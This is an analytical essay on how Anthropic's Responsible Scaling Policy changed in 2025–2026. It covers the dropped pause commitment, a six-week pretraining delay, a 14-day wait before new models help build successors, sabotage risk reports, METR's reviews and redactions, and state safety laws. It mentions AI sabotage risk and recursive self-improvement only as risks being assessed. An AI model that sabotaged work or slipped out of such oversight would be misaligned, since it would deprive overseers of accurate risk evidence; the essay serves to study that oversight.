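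Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, note that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) already let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

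Anthropic relaxed some smaller requirements too. According to its log of changes, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six after finishing one round three days late. It reasonably argued that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it also narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have found the original standard unrealistic, but changing it just as it took effect makes it harder to tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or making the standard easier to meet.

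The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 removed the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build alone.

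Competition is central to the argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which says that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. The race model describes much the same problem, in which a cautious team is more likely to lose. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

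Current costs explain little of Anthropic's decision to drop a promise about future safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and it kept them. It dropped the promise before it became expensive to keep. New York City similarly narrowed its audit law before any employer had to comply.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

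Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If the company had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much its models added to the risk. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund preferred an openly weaker policy to a strong one that the company would not follow. That is a good argument for being honest about the commitment, but honesty does not provide the protection that a real pause would have.

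Version 3.0 still contains two conditional commitments to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained that risk and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Both conditions are hard to meet. Amodei has written that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead, and the second condition fails if even one competitor is careless.

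### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed training anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. The company used the time partly to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

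Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the condition for ending this temporary safeguard. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell how much the delay changed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished training one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that the company was making other sacrifices, including moving researchers to safety. Comparing the delay with Anthropic's original training schedule would help settle the question.

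Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models speed up the creation of their successors. Amodei recommended that the law require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime. The waiting periods would have a larger effect if they applied throughout the period of rapid progress.

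| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

During each wait, researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would give. But these losses add up over successive models. The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, while Amodei proposed it only for significantly more capable models.

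Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice, but argues that making AI safe will take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement with China. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

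The 14-day wait could be valuable if a few weeks of extra testing would reveal most serious problems, even though it barely changes the date of full automation. But if Lifland is right that safety needs years of work, a company could make the wait permanent and still gain little from it.

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such measures, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Hiring would therefore give a company a commercial reason to keep a safeguard, one that race models usually leave out. But the evidence is his own account, and a competitor can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

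### How risk reports became routine

Anthropic expanded its promises about disclosure while scaling back those about pausing. In 2025 it wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage (autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe) by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed. According to METR (2025), its staff read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence, and both the report and the review were revised several times.

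When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report for every future model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy required a broader risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that posed significant extra risk. Anthropic published the first of these with the policy and the second on 14 August, ten days before the six-month limit.

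Anthropic had therefore made a pilot its own standard practice within about four months of METR's review, and had met its first deadline. The reports may now continue partly through inertia, since they have a schedule, designated reviewers and a place in company policy. Anthropic can still change that policy, as it did with the commitment to pause.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he writes that the August report disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to share. The eleven-month gap in the filters is an example. A company that expects to be punished for every admission has less reason to look for such gaps, much as New York employers have little reason to commission an audit that might be used against them.

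### What METR could see and what Anthropic removed

METR's access varied a great deal from one review to the next.

| METR's review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts and further non-public evidence | METR described the redactions in its review |
| February risk report, section on automated research | Draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | No specific redactions for METR to assess, but much of the evidence was not public |
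| August risk report, section on misalignment | The internal report only | Could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing |
| August risk report, section on automated research | Private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |
| Speed of Anthropic's AI research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks at the company, interviews and internal data | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

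In its review, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and said it was difficult to get accurate answers to such questions. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the company's August report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor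 above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's public sentence matched the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public would not have known how uncertain Anthropic was if an outsider had not read the private version.

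Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the estimate, and that they held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

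Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same and increase the risk. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing. METR partly solved this problem by keeping the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

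METR took no payment from Anthropic for this assessment, although it received free use of the company's models. This makes it more independent than the auditors that employers hire under New York's law. It still needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, so it could lose future access if it wrote a very hostile review.

METR's evaluations can also be much smaller. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also edit the summary of this evaluation. In a count of outside evaluations, each of these short checks would carry the same weight as the eleven-week investigation.

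Anthropic has allowed outside review more often than its policy requires. Version 3.0 of the policy requires a review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic largely decides whether its reports meet these conditions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewer.

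The first condition may now apply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under the original policy, meeting such a threshold would have raised the question of a pause, but now it mainly affects what Anthropic must report and who must check it.

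### Outside review across the industry

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with their own safety evaluations and published the results. It is unclear whether they have repeated the exercise. The two competitors must agree to each round, and neither has a routine for starting the next one by default.

A third party, METR, has since run a broader pilot. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. One pilot does not make outside review standard practice, but a neutral organiser can repeat it more easily than two rivals can.

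Anthropic has voluntarily gone further by giving METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, CyberScoop reports. Amodei wants the law to require this of all frontier companies. An evaluator inside the company can see whether staff follow a procedure, which a reader of published reports cannot. The company would also find it harder to let a safeguard lapse unnoticed, as long as the evaluator can report what it finds.

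### From voluntary policies to state laws

Written safety frameworks have spread more widely than any other measure described here. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large frontier developers to have such frameworks.

SB 53 requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law has similar publication requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

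The laws leave the most difficult decisions to the company, which chooses the capability thresholds, the safeguards for each one and the level of risk it will accept. It does not need the state's approval to release a model, whereas under California's staged vehicle permits a robotaxi company needs permission before it removes the driver. Under SB 53, a developer can also weaken its framework, for example by withdrawing a promise to pause, if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

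Enforcing these promises could also lead companies to promise less, since a developer that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to include only modest commitments. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so its more ambitious scaling policy remains voluntary. Separating the two may simply keep legal details out of a document about the company's main priorities, but readers have to check which document contains a promise before assuming that a state can enforce it.

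Amodei's proposals would leave companies less discretion. Besides the waiting period and embedded evaluators, he wants compulsory risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants the government to be able to block training or release if a model poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports the assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and power to block models, but he expects disputes over individual blocking decisions because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them.
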